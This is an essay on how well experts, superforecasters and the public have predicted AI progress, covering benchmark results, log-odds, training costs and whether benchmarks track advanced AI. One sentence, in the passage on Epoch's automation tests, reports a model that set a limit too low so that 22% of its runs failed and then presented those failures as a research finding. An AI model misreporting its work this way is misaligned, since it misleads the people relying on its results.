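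On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Its horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in late October he thought that forecast was on track. If he was right, all three groups' forecasts will have been much too low, even though they were made only eight months ahead.

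Not all of LEAP's errors were about test results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by July the two companies were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Prieto, by contrast, found that forecasters had, if anything, slightly overestimated economic measures.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers.

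A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. The optimists pointed to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems. The pessimists replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Many of them thought that solving one would require deep new concepts, which they doubted current AI could produce.

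The optimists were right. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the proof showed the equations can sometimes "blow up", or break down. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is often called the most famous problem in mathematics. He released 17 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

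Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single such event doesn't discredit the forecast. But AI solved its first Millennium problem about a year after the survey, well before the end of 2027, and the median expert must have thought a solution that early was even less likely than 10%.

Some of the low forecasts were defensible. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and many pessimists said this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Their forecasts were as much about when a prize would be awarded as about when a proof would be found. They may yet be right about 2027 if the question resolves only on an award. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) described the prizes as still unclaimed in December.

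But the two-year wait cannot explain the forecast for 2040, which was 15 years away. The median expert still saw a 40% chance that AI would not even substantially help to solve any of the problems by then. Other forecasters also expected a long wait. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had forecast and the question has stricter criteria, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

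Adding up these early results can mislead, because a forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030 can prove too pessimistic at any time before then but can't prove too optimistic until 2030. Anyone who scores LEAP's long-range forecasts in 2026 will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the panel is well calibrated. The same applies to the XPT's Olympiad question, which could be scored in 2025 only because AI had reached gold-medal level. This bias matters much less for the 2026 benchmark forecasts, which have only weeks left, and not at all for the XPT's 2024 benchmark forecasts.

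Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to be assisting with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, a modest underestimate of the actual 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

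## From benchmark scores to forecasts of advanced AI

Most people who cite the Hypermind contest care less about test scores than about when AI will be able to do most human work, or become dangerous. They must therefore also assume that forecasters who underestimate AI's benchmark scores expect advanced AI too late. That assumption is doubtful if the errors come from the way benchmarks work, or if benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close advanced AI is.

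### The shape of the curve

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while almost every problem is too hard, quickly once models start solving typical problems, and slowly again when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. Steady improvement in ability therefore produces uneven gains in percentage points.

Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They are 0 at a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above.

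Suppose a benchmark's best score starts at 5% and its log-odds rise by 1 each year. The yearly scores are then 5%, 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. A forecaster who expects last year's gain in percentage points to repeat would predict 43% in the year the score reaches 51%, and 97% in the year it reaches 89%. Her forecasts are too low while the yearly gains are growing and too high once they start shrinking.

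If the percentage scale had caused the crowd's error on MATH, the error should mostly disappear in log-odds.

| MATH score | Percent | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Record in August 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 |
| Crowd's median for 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 |
| Crowd's median for 2023 | 21% | −1.32 |
| Crowd's median for 2024 | 31% | −0.80 |
| Crowd's median for 2025 | 52% | +0.08 |
| Minerva in June 2022 | 50.3% | +0.01 |

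The crowd still underestimated progress on MATH when scores are measured in log-odds. It expected a gain of about 2.7 over nearly four years, and Minerva gained 2.6 in the first year. The percentage scale does exaggerate the error, since the first-year gain was 7.5 times what the crowd expected for that year in percentage points but only 3.9 times in log-odds. On MMLU, the choice of scale hardly matters because the ratio of actual to expected gain is almost the same on both.

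The forecasts that struck Steinhardt as wild also look less extreme in log-odds. In percentage points the crowd seemed to predict accelerating progress, but in log-odds it predicted a fairly steady rise of about 0.7 a year. After Minerva, the record kept rising faster than that, by about 1.2 a year until the end of 2024.

The crowd could have learned from earlier benchmarks that scores might rise quickly. Owain Evans suggested on LessWrong that forecasters use base rates, meaning how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. His example was LAMBADA, where scores rose by 2.5 in log-odds, almost the same as Minerva's gain on MATH. But a proper base rate would also include benchmarks on which scores barely moved. If scores had risen as fast as on LAMBADA on even one in ten comparable benchmarks, the crowd's 90% interval should have included a score of 50% on MATH.

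Base rates may also become unreliable. The LessWrong poster who compared the 2021 forecasts with the 2025 scores thought base rates would hold for a while, but expected AI to start speeding up its own development. The poster predicted more than two sudden accelerations and at least twice as many accelerations as slowdowns, measured by how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. The doubling time had dropped from seven months to four.

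### What saturated and faulty benchmarks hide

MATH is good evidence about forecasts from 2021, but a saturated benchmark cannot be used to detect new underestimates of AI progress. Scores on MATH are already close to the maximum, so someone who expects far too little of AI next year will make nearly the same MATH forecast as someone who expects the right amount.

Testing current forecasters therefore requires harder benchmarks, but models can reach near-perfect scores on these too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath. One replacement, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, is a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026.

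This turnover may itself make forecasters look too cautious. Researchers usually build a benchmark from problems that current AI fails, so scores start low on an S-curve, with their fastest growth still to come. Contests tend to ask about new benchmarks because nobody needs a forecast for a saturated one. They therefore test forecasters on the questions where caution is most likely to produce an underestimate, and the same people might do better on quantities that weren't chosen for their low starting values.

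Faulty benchmark questions can also change how accurate a forecast looks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Epoch's announcement as quoted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A forecast that looked accurate on the old version could therefore be too low on the corrected one, even though AI capabilities had not changed. In October 2026, Epoch announced verdicts on four other benchmarks and rated three as flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

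Even a sound test can be uninformative if its problems are poorly spread in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this happened with the Mathematical Olympiad gold medals, which the XPT's superforecasters had thought unlikely. The AI systems solved five of the six problems. None of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. The medals were therefore weak evidence of progress in the months before the contest. They still count against the superforecasters' predictions, which were made in 2022, when AI was far below that level.

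### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark scores. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest invited its readers to forecast that year's scores on five benchmarks, along with some of AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

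| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Problems from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
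| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but based that on a result of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%. The forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected result.

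The SWE-bench error was larger than it looks in percentage points, because each point near the top of the scale is a larger change in log-odds. From a baseline of 71.7%, the median respondent expected a gain of 1.1 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 0.5. On Cybench, the median respondent also expected a gain of 1.1, but the actual gain was 2.1. The forecasters therefore expected about twice the progress that occurred on SWE-bench and about half of what occurred on Cybench.

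Some respondents forecast high SWE-bench scores because they thought scores had entered the steep part of the S-curve and would soon be close to the maximum. On Cybench, some thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. They were wrong about the companies' behavior, but that is weak evidence about whether people underestimate the technology.

The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because people who answered before o3 were about 30% too low and those who answered afterward were about 10% too high.

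Still, these forecasts were much better than Hypermind's in 2021. Respondents could also give 80% credible intervals, and on average 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result. This is limited evidence of good calibration, since everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes, but it shows no sign of overconfidence.

The survey doesn't suggest that people who expect advanced AI soon are better at forecasting benchmarks. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The XPT likewise found almost no link between accuracy and views on long-term risk. The AI Digest respondents did, however, have a strong interest in the subject and several more years of results to study.

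They did worse on AI's effects. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

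By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But respondents again underestimated the danger from AI. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, and Epoch judged that AI reached that level.

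These forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks overall, but they were wrong about revenue by a factor of two and about public concern by a factor of three, and the two errors were in opposite directions. Better benchmark forecasts would not have fixed either error. A record of underestimating benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about whether someone will overestimate or underestimate AI's effects.

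### Spending on training

Forecasters can also misjudge how much companies will spend on AI. In the XPT, the median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030 were about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper considered this a massive underestimate, and Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

The experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. One commenter on Cotra and Piper's article suspected groupthink among the superforecasters, who seemed to defer to one another a lot. If Cotra was right about the trend, the discussion made the experts' forecasts worse.

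Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the forecasters' reasons for their low numbers. Some thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or expected a shortage of training data to keep models small. Those with higher forecasts stressed competition between rich companies.

Low expectations of spending cannot explain the crowd's first miss on MATH, however. The expensive part of Minerva was PaLM, and PaLM alone scored 8.8%, below the crowd's median forecast. The rest of Minerva's score came from cheap methods. Forecasters also don't always underestimate growth in computing. Prieto's review found that the Metaculus crowd had overestimated it. Spending matters more for long-range forecasts, because small differences in yearly growth compound.

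In 2023 Epoch released the Direct Approach, a model of when transformative AI will arrive. It estimates how much computing such AI would require from the way performance improves with scale, then estimates when bigger budgets and better algorithms will meet that requirement. For comparison, Hadshar replaced some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from the XPT. The XPT's own question defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

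| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of arrival by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 that the forecasters gave themselves | – | 3.75% | 16% |

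Growth in spending made the biggest difference to the results, closely followed by the rate at which algorithms improve. If the cost of the largest training run grew from $60 million in 2023, it would reach about $465 million in 2030 at Epoch's slowest rate and $5.6 billion at its fastest. The higher of the XPT medians rises from $60 million in 2024 to $180 million in 2030, only about 20% a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, since Epoch drew on research published after the tournament, and its inputs extend past trends and aren't presented as its staff's overall view.

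Correcting the forecasters' inputs brings the arrival of advanced AI forward by decades, which looks like strong support for the claim that they expect it too late. But the last row of the table shows a much larger disagreement between the forecasts they gave the organizers and what the model implies from their own inputs. For the superforecasters, that difference is 49 points on the chance of transformative AI by 2070, while replacing their inputs with Epoch's raises the chance by 23 points. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 49 and 11 points.

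So most of the disagreement was about whether enough computing power would transform the economy at all. A superforecaster could admit being badly wrong about training costs and still think transformative AI is unlikely by 2070.

### Do benchmarks track advanced AI?

People who agree about every benchmark can still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, the contest entrant who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was about 2031. Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly in how much they think benchmark progress means.

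Suppose two people in 2021 both expected MATH to be saturated in 2030. One thought advanced AI would follow five years later, and the other thought it would follow 40 years later because most of the obstacles had nothing to do with mathematics tests. MATH was saturated by about 2025. If nothing else changes their minds, both should now expect advanced AI five years sooner. The first person's forecast moves from 2035 to 2030, which shortens the wait from 2021 by about a third, and the second's moves from 2070 to 2065, which shortens it by about a tenth.

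The evidence for the second person's view comes from open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A plausible explanation, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes from *MIT Technology Review*, is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer. Computers can check answers to both MATH and MMLU questions, so the forecasters' large errors in the contest were on the kind of task where AI has improved fastest.

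In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch's own work by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models averaged 65% and did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

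A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fell short of the staff standard on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The benchmarks evidently didn't measure something that mattered for the work. Mantell and Stewart report that the October test had 11 tasks, all from one research organization, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere.

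Company data support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, as predicted from benchmark trends, with the length it completes at that rate inside AI companies. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The delay implied by this gap depends on whether the gap is growing. If task lengths double every four months in both settings, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months. That would make little difference to someone who expects advanced AI in the 2030s. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and a forecaster who extrapolates from benchmarks could expect advanced AI far too early.

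The best evidence on the other side is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score rose by 3.3 in log-odds, about as fast as MATH scores rose in the year of Minerva, even though paid projects are messier than contest mathematics. AI's weakness at open-ended work in one year is therefore a poor guide to the next. Anyone who treated the 2.5% as a lasting limit underestimated progress much as Hypermind's forecasters did.

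Even an agent that could do every such project might not transform the economy quickly. Narayanan points out that many software companies now have AI write almost all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. Kapoor and his co-authors similarly argue that faster drug discovery still leaves years of clinical trials.

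AI research may be less constrained, since it needs no patients and the companies doing it are eager to use their own models. A METR study from November 2026, which Newsroom America also describes, suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But when models tried to design new AI evaluations in the updated tests, they produced none that METR's researchers considered useful.
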